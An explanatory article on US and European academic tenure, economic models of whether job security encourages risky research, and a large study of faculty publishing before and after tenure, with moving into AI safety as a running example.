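# Academic tenure and changes of research direction, including moves into AI safety

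## Tenure, job security and what counts as a change of direction

Academic tenure is an indefinite appointment that a university can end only for cause or in exceptional circumstances such as a financial emergency. In the United States, universities grant or deny it after a trial period, known as the tenure track, that usually lasts five to seven years. A standard argument for tenure is that researchers who cannot easily lose their jobs will take risks and try new directions, and economists have modeled this argument formally. Whether it is right matters for any subject that needs established scientists to leave their existing research areas. One such subject is AI safety, which some tenured professors moved into, though many did not. It is research on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them.

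### How tenure works in the United States

Most US tenure rules descend from the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) agreed with an association of colleges. The statement gives tenure two purposes, which are to protect freedom of teaching, research and activity outside the university, and to provide enough economic security to attract able people to the profession. Encouraging risky research is not among these purposes, although later writers often attribute it to the statement. For example, Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), an article in a business school's magazine, gives the original economic purpose as letting scholars take on riskier projects.

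Before 1940, tenure usually came with the rank of full professor, so a junior teacher could serve for decades on contracts renewed each year. Under the Statement, probation may last at most seven years, and the university must give a year's notice to anyone it does not intend to keep, so the decision has to come by the sixth year. Practice has stayed close to that. In the AAUP's survey of tenure practices (2022), 96.8% of four-year institutions with a tenure system reported a probationary period of fixed length, and the average was 5.7 years. Most institutions will extend it for a new child or an illness in the family.

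The tenure decision is "up or out". A professor who passes keeps the job indefinitely, and one who fails works a final year and leaves. Candidates are therefore under pressure to have something to show by a known date. In the same survey, nearly 39% of large institutions had raised their standards for tenure within the previous five years. Among institutions of any size that had raised them, the change usually concerned research.

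Only a minority of US academics hold such posts. In fall 2023, about 23% of faculty had full-time tenured appointments, down from about 39% in 1987, and about another 9% were on the tenure track, according to the AAUP's *Data Snapshot*. The proportion is higher at the universities where most research happens. The NEA (2026), a teachers' union, reports that 61% of faculty at public research universities are tenured or on the tenure track.

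Changing one's subject was not among the common grounds for dismissal in the AAUP's *Policies on Academic Freedom, Dismissal for Cause, Financial Exigency, and Program Discontinuance* (2020), which covers the rules of 198 institutions. Incompetence was a ground at 65% of them, neglect of duty at 57%, and dishonesty or falsification at 34%. About 17% listed grounds related to poor performance. One allowed dismissal after two "Unsatisfactory" ratings in a row, so a professor there whose new project produced nothing for some years would have reason to worry. About 27% of institutions in the 2022 survey had periodic reviews of tenured staff that could end in termination.

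The procedure protects professors as much as the list of grounds does. The AAUP's *Recommended Institutional Regulations on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, a model code that universities may adopt or adapt, requires a university to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence before an elected faculty committee. The cause must bear directly on the person's fitness as a teacher or researcher. The code also permits layoffs when a financial crisis compromises the academic integrity of the whole institution, or when a university closes a department for educational reasons. Universities' own rules are often looser. Only a third of institutions with a policy on closing programmes limited the grounds to educational reasons, and among research universities the share was 19%. Some state legislatures have also narrowed tenure in recent years.

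### Permanent posts in Europe

Most European professors have comparable security, though many have it through open-ended contracts or civil servant status. Eurydice's *Academic Staff in Europe* (2025), a comparison by the European Union's education information network, found that in around two thirds of higher education systems more than 90% of university professors hold contracts with no end date. In fewer than half of the systems, at least some academics are civil servants, a status that several countries are phasing out. German professors are generally civil servants, and a university can remove a tenured one only under narrow conditions, such as a conviction in disciplinary or criminal proceedings. In Portugal, the guarantee of a job holds even if the institution is reorganised. Junior staff in Europe mostly work on fixed-term contracts.

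The main differences from the American pattern are when academics get permanent posts and, in many countries, the lack of a single all-or-nothing review. French academics can enter a permanent civil-service post between the ages of 28 and 38, according to Times Higher Education's *How to give the next generation of scholars a career boost*, and British and Irish lecturers can also get permanent contracts early. Some European universities have adopted the tenure track from the American system. The League of European Research Universities (LERU) defines it as a fixed-term contract that leads to a permanent post at a higher level after a successful evaluation, without a new competition for the job.

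In Britain, a permanent academic contract can fall short of tenure. Academics there once commonly held their posts until retirement and could lose them only for "good cause", such as serious misconduct or incapacity, according to Times Higher Education's *Memories of jobs for life*. Under the *Education Reform Act 1988*, commissioners rewrote universities' statutes to allow redundancies among staff appointed or promoted on or after 20 November 1987. Parliament also told the commissioners to protect academics' freedom to voice unpopular opinions without risking their jobs. But the Act's definition of redundancy includes cases where a university needs less "work of a particular kind", so an academic's line of work is less protected than their opinions.

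### What the protection covers

Helen Brandt, an invented example used from here on, is a computer scientist at an American university who won tenure at 38. She is best known for software that finds tumours in medical scans, and she also works on image compression. The university pays her for nine months of the year. A health agency's grant covers her summer salary, along with a postdoctoral researcher, a technician and two doctoral students.

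Suppose Brandt now wants to study whether an AI system might conceal its aims from the people testing it. Tenure protects her post and her base salary. Her dean cannot dismiss her because the topic seems odd or, at most institutions, because she publishes little for a few years while she learns it. Job security here means protection against losing one's post because of what one works on or how well it goes.

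Tenure protects almost nothing else that she needs for research. The health agency did not fund her to study deceptive machines and may not renew her grant, in which case she would lose her postdoc and technician. Her students have no tenure and will look for jobs with whatever papers they have written, so moving into a field with few posts and no obvious journals puts their careers at risk as well as her own. Reviewers can still reject her papers, and colleagues can decide that she is no longer as good a researcher. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists grant money, prizes and the respect of peers among the incentives that may keep professors working hard after tenure. The same incentives can discourage them from changing direction. This pressure is probably strongest in laboratory subjects, which depend on outside funding and teams of junior researchers,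 while a mathematician who works alone has much less to lose by moving.

### Kinds of change

"Changing direction" can mean several different things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another. If Brandt starts on deceptive AI and keeps both her older lines going, she has added a topic. If she lets the image compression lapse, she has also abandoned one. She has switched completely only if she gives up the tumour scans as well. Tripodi and colleagues sort papers in roughly this way, grouping each professor's work into topics by shared references and then checking whether each topic appears before tenure, after it, or both. They found almost no complete switches. A professor who "moved into AI safety" may therefore spend only part of their working time on it.

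Other researchers measure the distance travelled. Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, describe a physicist's early papers by the share that falls in each of 67 subfields, do the same for the late papers, and compare the two sets of shares. Written as vectors *g₁* (early) and *g₂* (late), the change of direction is

J = 1 − (*g₁* · *g₂*) / (|*g₁*| |*g₂*|),

which is 0 when the mix of topics has not changed and 1 when the two sets have nothing in common. Suppose Brandt began with half her papers on scans and half on compression. If she adds the new topic and divides her papers equally among all three, J comes to about 0.18. If she drops compression and splits her papers between scans and the new topic, J is 0.5. A complete switch scores 1. The measure picks up the degree of change well, but a middling score cannot show whether someone added a topic or abandoned one.

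A separate distinction is whether work is new to the researcher or new to science. Brandt's study of deceptive AI is new to her even if fifty other people are already doing it with the same methods. She could also study tumour scans all her life and produce something new to science, for example by applying a technique from auction theory that nobody had thought to use on medical images. Studies usually measure newness to science as novelty, meaning how unusual a paper's combination of cited sources is compared with earlier science. Arguments that tenure gives researchers freedom to explore often fail to distinguish between the two kinds of newness. Newness to the researcher is the relevant kind for entry into an existing field such as AI safety.

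### AI safety as a new direction

Much of AI safety is called alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Its modern form grew largely outside universities, from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. A few established academics took it up, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. Until quite recently, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the news site Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, likened their suspicion to that felt toward a religious recruiter, but said alignment is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. A professor who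 won tenure before that shift had almost certainly won it for other work, so entering AI safety meant a change of direction. It also meant risking one's standing, which tenure does not protect, and that risk was larger in 2014 than it is today.

### Would the same person have moved without tenure?

To credit tenure with Brandt's move, we would need to know what she would have done without it, at the same age and with the same beliefs about AI, but nobody can observe that. "Without tenure" is also ambiguous, since it could mean awaiting a tenure decision, on a renewable contract, or in a permanent job at a company. An assistant professor two years from tenure review has a strong reason to postpone speculative work. If she waits and then moves the year after getting tenure, the tenure system has delayed her move and may have had no other effect.

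Comparing how often tenured and untenured researchers change direction does not show the effect of tenure, because universities do not grant tenure at random. *Committee Recommends a More Transparent Tenure Process* (Harvard Magazine, 2021) reports that 70% of the associate professors who went through tenure review at Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences between 2009 and 2020 received it, and the committees presumably chose them on the strength of their records. Any difference between the groups may therefore be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from differences in who gets tenure rather than from tenure itself.

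A hypothetical example shows how badly a comparison of researchers with and without tenure can mislead. Suppose 1,000 researchers come up for review, half of them steady specialists and half restless by temperament. Committees give tenure to 450 of the steady researchers and 250 of the restless ones. Later, 2% of the steady and 10% of the restless take up AI safety, whether or not they have tenure. Among the 700 with tenure, 34 people move, or 4.9%. Among the 300 without it, 26 move, or 8.7%. Tenure appears to almost halve the chance of moving, although it had no effect. If the committees had preferred restless candidates, tenure would have appeared to encourage moves.

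Two studies give some reason to expect the first pattern. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) found that scientists who switched topics often in their first twelve years published less and drew fewer citations per paper, which would probably hurt their chances of tenure. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) found that the better cited a scientist's past papers are, the less likely the next one is to change area. Both results are correlations among scientists in general, and neither comes from tenure decisions. But they suggest that selecting for early success may favor people who were already inclined to stay in their area.

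Publication records also underrepresent researchers who stop publishing. Yu and colleagues found that physicists who moved further from their early topics gained more in citations, but their sample included only authors with at least sixteen papers. They warn that it leaves out anyone who tried a new area and failed to publish enough. Such data likewise leave out professors who are denied tenure and leave research.

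Following one person through the tenure decision removes some of these difficulties, because Brandt's temperament is presumably much the same at 37 and at 39. But by 39 she is also better known and perhaps tired of studying tumours, and AI itself may have changed a good deal. To isolate the effect of job security, one would want some people to receive it and others not, at the same time and for reasons unrelated to their taste in problems.

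## Economic models of why job security might or might not encourage risky research

Experiments on tenure are hard to arrange, so economists have mostly used models to study whether job security encourages risky research. They write down what a researcher gains and loses from each choice, then work out which choice leaves the researcher best off. A model cannot establish how professors behave, but it can help clarify what must be true for job security to change their decisions.

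### A gamble with and without tenure

Suppose Brandt is two years from her tenure review. She can write another paper on tumour scans, which is certain to earn her 1 unit of credit, or try an untested way of reading scans, which has a 20% chance of working and would earn her 6 units if it did. The untested method would earn her 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 units on average, so she would choose it if she cared only about expected credit.

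Now suppose that she would also lose her job if the gamble failed, and that the job is worth J to her in the same units. The gamble is then worth 1.2 − 0.8J, and it beats the safe paper only if J is below 0.25. Almost anyone would value an academic post at more than a quarter of the credit from one ordinary paper, so she writes the safe paper. Once she has tenure, she no longer risks losing J, and the gamble is always the better choice. This is a simple version of the standard argument for tenure. It exaggerates the risk, since one failed project rarely ends a career, but a smaller risk of dismissal also makes the gamble less attractive.

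Suppose instead that the risky project is the one on deceptive AI, which is outside her field. She has no record there and does not know the methods, and we assume this halves her chance of success to 10%. The halving is only an assumption, though citation studies do find a penalty for changing fields. The risky project is now worth 0.6 on average, which is less than the safe paper even when her job is not at stake, so tenure no longer changes her choice.

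Tenure could change Brandt's decision again if success were worth more. At a 10% chance of success, she moves with tenure if success would bring her more than 10. If her job is worth 2 and she would lose it by failing, she moves without tenure only if success would bring her more than 28. Tenure therefore changes her decision only when success is worth between 10 and 28. That value depends on what she cares about, and a professor who believes that AI could do enormous harm may value success in AI safety far more than journals and prize committees would.

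### Manso's model of exploration

The example takes the rewards as given. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) instead asked which rewards an employer should offer to get someone to try new things. He applied his model mainly to executive pay, but it fits a laboratory just as well.

The work lasts two periods, and each ends in success or failure. In each period the worker can idle, use a known method or try a new one. The known method succeeds with probability *p₁*, which everybody knows. Nobody knows the new method's probability, *p₂*, and the only way to learn about it is to try. Manso assumes that

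E[*p₂*] < *p₁* < E[*p₂* | success].

The new method looks worse than the old one at first, but one success would make it look better than the old one. A worker who explores tries the new method first, keeps it if it succeeds and goes back to the old one if it fails. A worker who exploits uses the old method twice.

Leaving pay aside for the moment, exploring produces at least as many successes on average when

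E[*p₂*] ≥ *p₁* / (1 + E[*p₂* | success] − *p₁*).

Suppose the old method works half the time, while the new one has a 45% chance of working, which would rise to 80% after a success. The right-hand side is about 38%, which is below 45%, so the new method is worth trying. Exploring yields 1.085 successes on average over the two periods, against 1 for exploiting. The gain comes entirely in the second period, because the new method has worse odds in the first. With more periods the gain would be larger, since the worker could use a discovery for longer. By the same logic, a professor of 39 has more to gain from exploring than one who is about to retire.

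Pay is difficult to set because the employer sees successes and failures but cannot see which method the worker used, or whether she worked at all. Suppose a period's work takes 3 units of effort with the old method and 3.6 with the new one, and an idle worker still succeeds 20% of the time by luck. Manso's formulas then give two very different contracts.

The cheapest way for the employer to get exploitation is to pay 10 for every success, which is ordinary performance pay. After subtracting her effort, the worker expects 4 from exploiting and 3.98 from exploring, so she stays with the old method even though exploring would produce more. Idling would also leave her with 4, but by assumption she breaks ties in the employer's favor.

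To encourage exploration, the employer pays nothing for a success in the first period. A worker who succeeds twice earns about 19.7, while a worker who succeeds only once earns 10 if the success comes second and nothing if it comes first. Paying for early success would encourage the worker to keep using the old method, which is more likely to succeed early. Waiting also gives the employer better evidence of what the worker did, since an explorer has a 36% chance of succeeding twice and an exploiter only 25%.

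For some projects that are unlikely to succeed, the employer may even do best to reward failure. Manso calls exploration "radical" when an early failure is stronger evidence that the worker tried the new method than two successes would be. In that case, a bonus for early failure can be the cheapest way to keep her from sticking to the safe method, if it is combined with a large reward for later success so that she doesn't idle.

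Late rewards work only if the worker trusts the employer to pay them. A series of one-period contracts can reproduce the scheme that encourages exploitation but not the one that encourages exploration. If the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will get anyone to try it. An academic whose contract comes up for renewal every year works under roughly this kind of arrangement.

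The threat of dismissal can encourage or discourage exploration, depending on what the worker would otherwise do. Suppose the employer pays 10 per success and fires anyone who fails in the first period, and that a fired worker earns nothing elsewhere. The worker now expects 3 from exploiting, 2.88 from exploring and 2.4 from idling. The threat makes idling much less attractive than either kind of work, but it also widens the gap between exploiting and exploring from 0.02 to 0.12. If the worker would otherwise idle, the threat can help persuade her to explore. If she would otherwise fall back on the old method, the employer should promise to keep her after a failure, even when firing her would by then be profitable.

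Manso gives tenure as an example of such a promise, and says that research departments in universities and businesses often grant it. Masten (2023), in *Faculty Privilege*, knows of no business that grants tenure, and objects that Manso gives no evidence that businesses often do.

Even universities fit the model only loosely. For about six years before the tenure decision, a university rewards early success, which in the model encourages people to stick to known methods. Manso replies, in effect, that assistant professors also have a guaranteed period in which they cannot be dismissed, but it is short compared with the time it can take to learn a new field. Tenure then provides tolerance for failure but no reward for later success, which has to come from raises, prizes or outside offers.

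Permission to fail also doesn't remove every reason to avoid failing. Manso reports that Bank of America gave a team 25 branches for testing new services, with a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of the tests failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were trying to win over the rest of the bank and couldn't do so with too many failures. A tenured professor who needs the respect of colleagues and grant reviewers has much the same worry.

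### When failure looks like idleness

In Manso's model, the employer designs the contract, but in academic science, researchers largely set one another's rewards through hiring, refereeing and prizes. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) models a scientific community that sets rewards this way but can observe only what its members publish, not how hard they worked or which of their risky projects failed.

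Each researcher in the model chooses a level of risk *r* and a level of effort *e*, both between 0 and 1. Risk is the chance that the project yields nothing publishable even if the researcher works flat out, and riskier projects are worth more when they come off. Effort is costly to the researcher, while risk in itself is not. The researcher picks *r* and *e* to make the following as large as possible:

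∫ *u*(*w*(*v*)) *F*(d*v*; *r*, *e*) − *c*(*e*).

Here *v* is the scientific value of the result, *F* is its probability distribution, and *w*(*v*) is the reward the community gives for it. The researcher gets satisfaction *u* from the reward, and *c* is the cost of effort. Satisfaction rises more slowly as rewards grow, so researchers dislike risking their livelihoods.

If the community could observe effort, it would pay everyone who worked hard the same amount regardless of results, and researchers would take as much risk as was best for science, even if nobody could observe that risk. When effort is hidden, flat pay gives people no reason to work, so the community has to reward a publishable result more than no result. This premium penalizes anyone whose risky project fails. Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep describe the same difficulty in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*,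 writing that failed innovation "looks a lot like shirking".

The community could restore researchers' willingness to take risks by giving enormous rewards for major discoveries, but that would leave many hard-working people with very little, and its members prefer flatter rewards and safer science. In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, average output is *e* × *r*(1 − *r*), where *e* is effort and *r* is risk. Output peaks at 0.25 when researchers work at full effort and take a risk of one half. Under the rewards the community prefers, researchers take less risk and make less effort, and output is about 0.203, roughly a fifth below the peak.

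The paper's proof that researchers take too little risk covers only the case where effort affects whether a result is publishable. For the case where effort also affects how good the result is, the paper gives a second numerical example and an argument that the same logic should carry over. In the model, all researchers are alike and each attempts a single project. In practice, someone like Brandt can reduce her risk by continuing to publish on tumours while she tries something new, which may be one reason professors so rarely switch completely.

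The model does not include tenure. Gross and Bergstrom count prestige as part of the "wage", along with income and jobs, whereas tenure secures only the post and its salary. If tenure secured the whole wage, the model would imply that a researcher had no reason to avoid risk or to do any work.

The earlier example can be extended to this case by assuming that Brandt's satisfaction is the square root of her total reward, as in Gross and Bergstrom's calculations, and that her job is not at risk. With no other income, the safe paper gives her a satisfaction of √1 = 1, while the gamble on tumour scans gives an average of 0.2 × √6, or about 0.49. She refuses the gamble although its average credit is higher. With a guaranteed salary worth 5, her total satisfaction is about 2.449 from the safe paper and averages about 2.452 from the gamble, so the salary leads her to slightly prefer the gamble.

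The salary has also given her less reason to work. Without it, finishing the safe paper raised her satisfaction from 0 to 1. With it, the paper adds only about 0.21. If the effort of writing the paper lowers her satisfaction by 0.3, she would have written it without the salary but will not write it now. Whether security leads to bolder research or to less research therefore depends on what else keeps a professor working, such as curiosity or ambition.

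### Effort, screening and other duties

The simplest rival account is that people work less hard once they cannot be fired for it. Tenure does largely remove that threat. Cater, Lew and Pivato, in *The Efficiency of Tenure Contracts in Academic Employment*, note that legal scholars' reviews of US case law contain no case of a university dismissing a tenured professor mainly for doing too little research. They also cite a 1989 Carnegie Foundation survey in which 4.7% of tenured faculty at universities with doctoral programmes, and 36.4% at other institutions, reported no publications in the previous two years and no current research. Complete inactivity in research was therefore rare at the universities where most research happens, although these figures do not include people who had only slowed down.

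A decline in research effort need not come from removing the threat of dismissal. In Cater and colleagues' own model, universities make money from research because students want to be taught by people with strong records. A discovery at 35 can attract students for thirty years and one at 60 for only a few, so the university does best to encourage less research effort as a professor ages. The same reasoning explains why it sets a high standard early in a career and none afterwards. A professor who has met the standard has a record that keeps bringing in tuition, which the university would lose if it dismissed her over a bad spell. Professors in this model would have good reason to do less research later in life under other contracts too.

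Kou and Zhou (2009), in *Multi-Tasking vs. Screening*, argue that a university might want weak research incentives. It can count papers but cannot measure teaching well, so strong rewards for research would pull professors away from their students. Fixed pay and a secure job avoid this. But if the university offered these terms to every applicant, it would either attract weak candidates at a high wage or lose strong ones at a low wage. A trial period with a publication target screens out weak candidates before they receive these terms.

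Kou and Zhou write about ability, but a trial period could also screen for motivation. Six years of hard work with an uncertain outcome are easier for someone who enjoys research, so those who pass may be people who would keep working hard without the threat of dismissal. Job security would then reduce their effort only slightly, and part of what they do next would be due to selection rather than security.

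Tenured professors may also publish less because universities often ask them to run departments and sit on committees. Brogaard and colleagues reason that a researcher who has less time and can tell promising projects from weak ones will drop the weak ones first. She would publish fewer papers in total but about as many highly successful ones, so those would make up a larger share of her work.

Masten uses these duties to explain tenure. A scholar's value to other universities depends on her accumulated research, so three years running a department can lower what she could earn elsewhere for the rest of her career. She will agree to do it only if she trusts her own university to keep paying her, and strong protection against dismissal gives her reason to. Changing fields can involve a similar sacrifice. While Brandt learns about deceptive AI, she publishes less and other universities lose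 interest in hiring her, and tenure doesn't restore those outside offers.

### Siow, specialisation and hiring

In *Tenure and Other Unusual Personnel Practices in Academia*, Siow (1998) describes three problems that universities face as knowledge expands: professors specialise, research goes out of date, and professors know things that their employers do not. He argues that tenure eases these problems in combination with peer review, outside offers and other academic customs.

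The part of Siow's argument that later economists discuss most is about how professors divide their time between research and teaching. As Kou and Zhou explain it, researchers become less productive with age, so older professors ought to spend more of their time teaching. But other universities can see only publications, so a professor who wants an outside offer to bargain with will do too much research. Tenure reduces that pressure. Cater and colleagues find the idea plausible but ask why universities that want less research from older staff also give them research grants, sabbaticals and laboratories. Siow's argument gives no reason to expect riskier projects after tenure.

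Kou and Zhou credit the economists McPherson and Winston with a different argument, based on risk. Scientific progress requires people to specialise, but a specialist may find that colleagues cannot judge her work or that her subject has gone out of fashion. Without protection, cautious people would specialise too little. This is a case for job security, but it supports staying in a field more than leaving one. Tenure lets a professor spend fifteen years on a narrow subject, after which she has more to lose by moving and can stay even if interest in the subject fades. Critics of tenure object to this when they say it stops universities from replacing people whose specialty is obsolete.

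*Incentives in Academics* (Carmichael, 1988) justifies tenure without making any claim about risk, and its argument could be right even if tenure had never led anyone to try anything new. It starts from the fact that only the existing members of a department can judge who would be good at its subject. If a university could replace them with the people they recommend, they would have reason to recommend weaker candidates. With tenure, they can hire people better than themselves without risking their own jobs.

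Masten objects to nearly all these theories on the grounds that the problems they describe are common outside universities. Companies also need innovation, and their managers also fear being replaced by talented recruits, yet companies rarely promise anyone a job for life. This is a good objection to the theories as explanations of why universities have tenure, but a weaker one to the claim that tenure affects what professors work on, since an arrangement can change behavior whatever the reasons for adopting it. The comparison with companies suggests that people will do risky work without lifetime security if an employer tolerates failure and rewards success in other ways.

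### What each account predicts after tenure

The accounts imply different publication records for professors. In the table, hit papers are among the most cited in their field and year, and failures include abandoned projects and papers that hardly anyone cites. Few of these economists wrote about all four outcomes, so many of the entries extend their reasoning.

A fall in output is consistent with most of the accounts, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. A rise in failures could come from bolder projects or from less effort, and a scholar studying publication lists can't tell which, just as the scientific community can't in Gross and Bergstrom's model. Hit papers are more informative, because successful risk-taking should produce more of them and reduced effort should produce fewer. But a professor who moves to a new field and succeeds half as often there may have fewer papers and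 fewer hits while working as hard as ever. Scholars also have to look at what the papers are about to distinguish her from someone who has slowed down.

| Account | Papers per year | Hit papers | Failures | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security frees people to explore (Manso) | Fewer at first | More, after a delay | More | More |
| Secure salary with hidden effort (extending Gross and Bergstrom) | Fewer | Unclear, since risk rises and effort falls | More | More, if effort holds up |
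| Less effort without the threat of dismissal | Fewer | Fewer | More weak or unfinished work | Fewer, since a new field takes work to learn |
| Less time left to benefit from research (Cater and colleagues) | Falling over the career | Falling over the career | No clear prediction | Fewer late in the career |
| The trial selects self-driven people (extending Kou and Zhou) | Steady | Steady | Steady | No change caused by tenure |
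| More administrative duties (Brogaard and colleagues) | Fewer | About the same number, a larger share | Fewer | No clear prediction |
| Older professors shift to teaching (Siow) | Falling with age | Falling with age | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Protection for specialists (McPherson and Winston) | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Fewer |
| Honest hiring (Carmichael) | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

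## The largest publication study: 12,611 US faculty before and after tenure

Publication records can test some of the predictions in the table above. Tripodi and colleagues ran the largest such test, published in PNAS in 2025. They followed 12,611 American professors from five years before tenure through five years after it. Most took up something new after tenure, but it is much less certain that tenure was the reason.

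### Who is in the study

The study combines seven sources of data. The main one is the Academic Analytics Research Center's 2011–2020 census of tenured and tenure-track faculty at American universities that grant doctorates. Two large research universities supplied personnel records. Papers and citations came from SciSciNet, an open database of about 134 million publications, and the authors repeated their main analyses with Scopus, a commercial database. They built comparison groups from another publication database and an archive of doctoral dissertations.

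The census lists 314,141 people, most of whom did not win tenure during the decade it covers. After the authors removed records with missing or inconsistent details, 293,047 people remained, of whom 48,724 rose from assistant to associate professor in that time. The census gives job titles rather than contracts, so the authors treated this promotion as the moment of tenure. Kellogg Insight points out that promotion and tenure do not coincide at some universities, and such cases would blur any change at tenure. The personnel records from the two universities do state who has tenure, and the trend in publication rates there also changed at about the tenure year.

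Further checks on the promotion dates and publication records brought the number down to 41,246. The authors then kept only the 14,687 people promoted between 2012 and 2015, so that everyone had five years of papers after tenure and the pandemic would have little influence. They dropped people who won tenure less than four or more than 25 years after their doctorate, people whose papers fitted no single discipline, and particle physicists, whose papers have unusual numbers of authors and citations. They also dropped everyone in art, history and philosophy, because tenure in the humanities often depends on books rather than articles. That left 12,611 people in 15 disciplines. When they relaxed most of these filters, they found similar trends in output, hit papers and novelty among about 38,000 people.

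The study's 15 disciplines include computer science, the field many AI safety researchers come from. It does not cover philosophers such as Bostrom. It also cannot detect late moves, because a professor who took up AI safety ten years after tenure would count as not having changed direction.

### How the study finds new topics

For each professor, the authors drew a network with one point for every paper. They linked two papers if both cited at least one of the same works, and gave the link more weight the more references the papers shared. An algorithm then divided the network into groups of closely linked papers, and each group counts as a topic. The algorithm looks for the division with the highest modularity, *Q*, which is the sum over all groups of

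*w* / *m* − (*d* / 2*m*)².

Here *w* is the total weight of the links inside a group, *m* is the total weight of all links in the network, and *d* is the total weight of each paper's links, summed over the papers in the group. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is the share that would lie there if links were placed at random.

Suppose Brandt has written three papers on tumour scans and three on deceptive AI. Any two papers on the same subject share two references, and any two on different subjects share one, perhaps a standard work on neural networks. Treating the six papers as two topics gives a modularity of about 0.07, and treating them as one gives 0, so the algorithm finds two topics. If the AI papers all came after tenure, she has started a new topic. But if every pair shared the same number of references, splitting the papers into two topics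 would give −0.1, and the algorithm would find no new topic.

A "topic" here depends on how one person's papers cluster, and two topics can be closely related. A specialist in lung tumours could start a new topic by moving to liver tumours. The groups still have some meaning. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* used nearly the same method on physicists and found that papers in the same group tended to share official subject codes.

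A topic counts as new if all its papers came after tenure, abandoned if they all came before, and continued otherwise. A paper that shares no references with the person's other papers belongs to no topic. The analysis covers only the 8,963 people with at least five papers before tenure and five after. This leaves out nearly 30% of the sample, including anyone who published very little after tenure because a new field took years to learn.

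### What professors did after tenure

About two thirds of professors started at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about one third abandoned at least one, though the shares varied by discipline. Almost all kept working on at least one old topic.

The method makes complete switches hard to find. Suppose Brandt stops working on tumour scans the day she wins tenure, but a paper she had already submitted comes out the following year. Tumour scans then count as a continued topic because she has papers on them from before and after tenure. Some professors who gave up all their old work may be missed this way, but probably not many, since most have students and grants that tie them to existing projects for some time.

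In all 15 disciplines, professors published fewer and fewer papers on their old topics after tenure. Where total output held steady, papers on new topics made up the difference. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, because a new topic has no papers before tenure and an old one can only continue or end.

Tripodi and colleagues also compared papers by the roughly 5,000 people who started a new topic, counting a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its subfield and year. The hit rate was highest for papers written before tenure on topics the person later kept. Papers on those same topics had a substantially lower hit rate after tenure, lower than that of papers on new topics. The researchers suggest that the older topics were yielding diminishing returns.

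These figures, though encouraging, do not give the odds of success for a professor deciding whether to try a new topic, because the comparison leaves out most failures. If Brandt spends two years on deceptive AI and publishes nothing, or publishes one paper unconnected to her other work, no new topic appears in her record. The authors say that the result applies only to people who succeeded in starting a new topic. People also choose when to move, and may do so only when they have found a promising problem.

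### How the study measures novelty

Papers on new topics also scored higher for novelty. The score comes from Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*. One of them, the economist Benjamin Jones, is also an author of the tenure study. They took every pair of works in a paper's reference list and looked at which journals the two works came from. They then counted how often each pair of journals occurred across all papers of that year, and compared this with how often it occurred when a computer shuffled the citations at random. The score for a pair of journals is

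*z* = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

A positive score means that researchers cite the two journals together more often than they would by chance. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

A paper's score is the 10th percentile of its pairs' scores, and Tripodi and colleagues call the paper novel if its score is below zero. This roughly means that at least a tenth of its pairs are rarer than chance would predict. The standard is not strict, since about 41% of papers from the 1980s and 1990s met it. Researchers still use it, for example in *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026), a study of large scientific facilities.

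The score measures how unusual a paper's citations are, which is only loosely related to how unusual its ideas are. Brandt's study of deceptive AI might not count as novel, however odd her colleagues found it, if it cited only the usual machine learning journals. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, compared a revised version of the score with the opinions of experts who recommend and label biomedical papers. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.47% increase in the expected number of experts who labelled the paper a "new finding". So the score is related to experts' judgements of novelty, but not very strongly. Tripodi and colleagues used this revised version as a check, comparing each paper with others from the same subfield and year, and got similar results.

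The share of novel papers tended to rise over the eleven years, and professors tended to publish their most novel paper after tenure. To check that this second tendency wasn't only due to many professors publishing more papers after tenure, the authors compared the actual order of each person's papers with 100 random reshufflings. The tendency remained. Kellogg Insight overstates this by writing that professors "almost always" published their most novel article after tenure.

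The increase is also small. In one supplementary analysis, which compares papers by the same person and adjusts for differences between subfields, the share of novel papers was 1.6 percentage points higher after tenure. Adjusting for differences between journals instead gave an increase of 0.7 points. The average professor in the sample published about 32 papers over the eleven years. If half of them came after tenure, the larger estimate amounts to one extra novel paper for every four professors.

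Growing research groups could produce an increase this large even if professors' interests stayed the same. Uzzi and colleagues found that 49.7% of papers with three or more authors were novel, compared with about 36% of single-author papers. Tripodi and colleagues accounted for the number of authors in a separate analysis and report consistent results, so larger teams probably don't explain the whole increase.

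### Output and hit papers

Publication rates changed more abruptly than novelty did. On average, they rose steeply during the tenure track, peaked in the year before tenure and then stayed near that level. The pattern was the same at universities of different ranks.

After tenure, output fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Earlier research on economists had also found a fall. Output held steady in the other ten disciplines, which include computer science and mostly organise research in laboratories or large teams, with grants, postdocs and doctoral students. Most professors in these ten disciplines published more per year after tenure than before, while most in the other five published less. Hardly anyone in any discipline stopped publishing, and far more people doubled their output.

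These figures count against the idea that professors generally stop working once they cannot be fired. They are weaker evidence about how hard a professor in a laboratory field works, because her name goes on papers that her students and postdocs largely wrote. The same pattern appears in papers on which the professor was the last author, but the last author in these fields is usually the head of the laboratory, so this does not show how much of the work she did herself.

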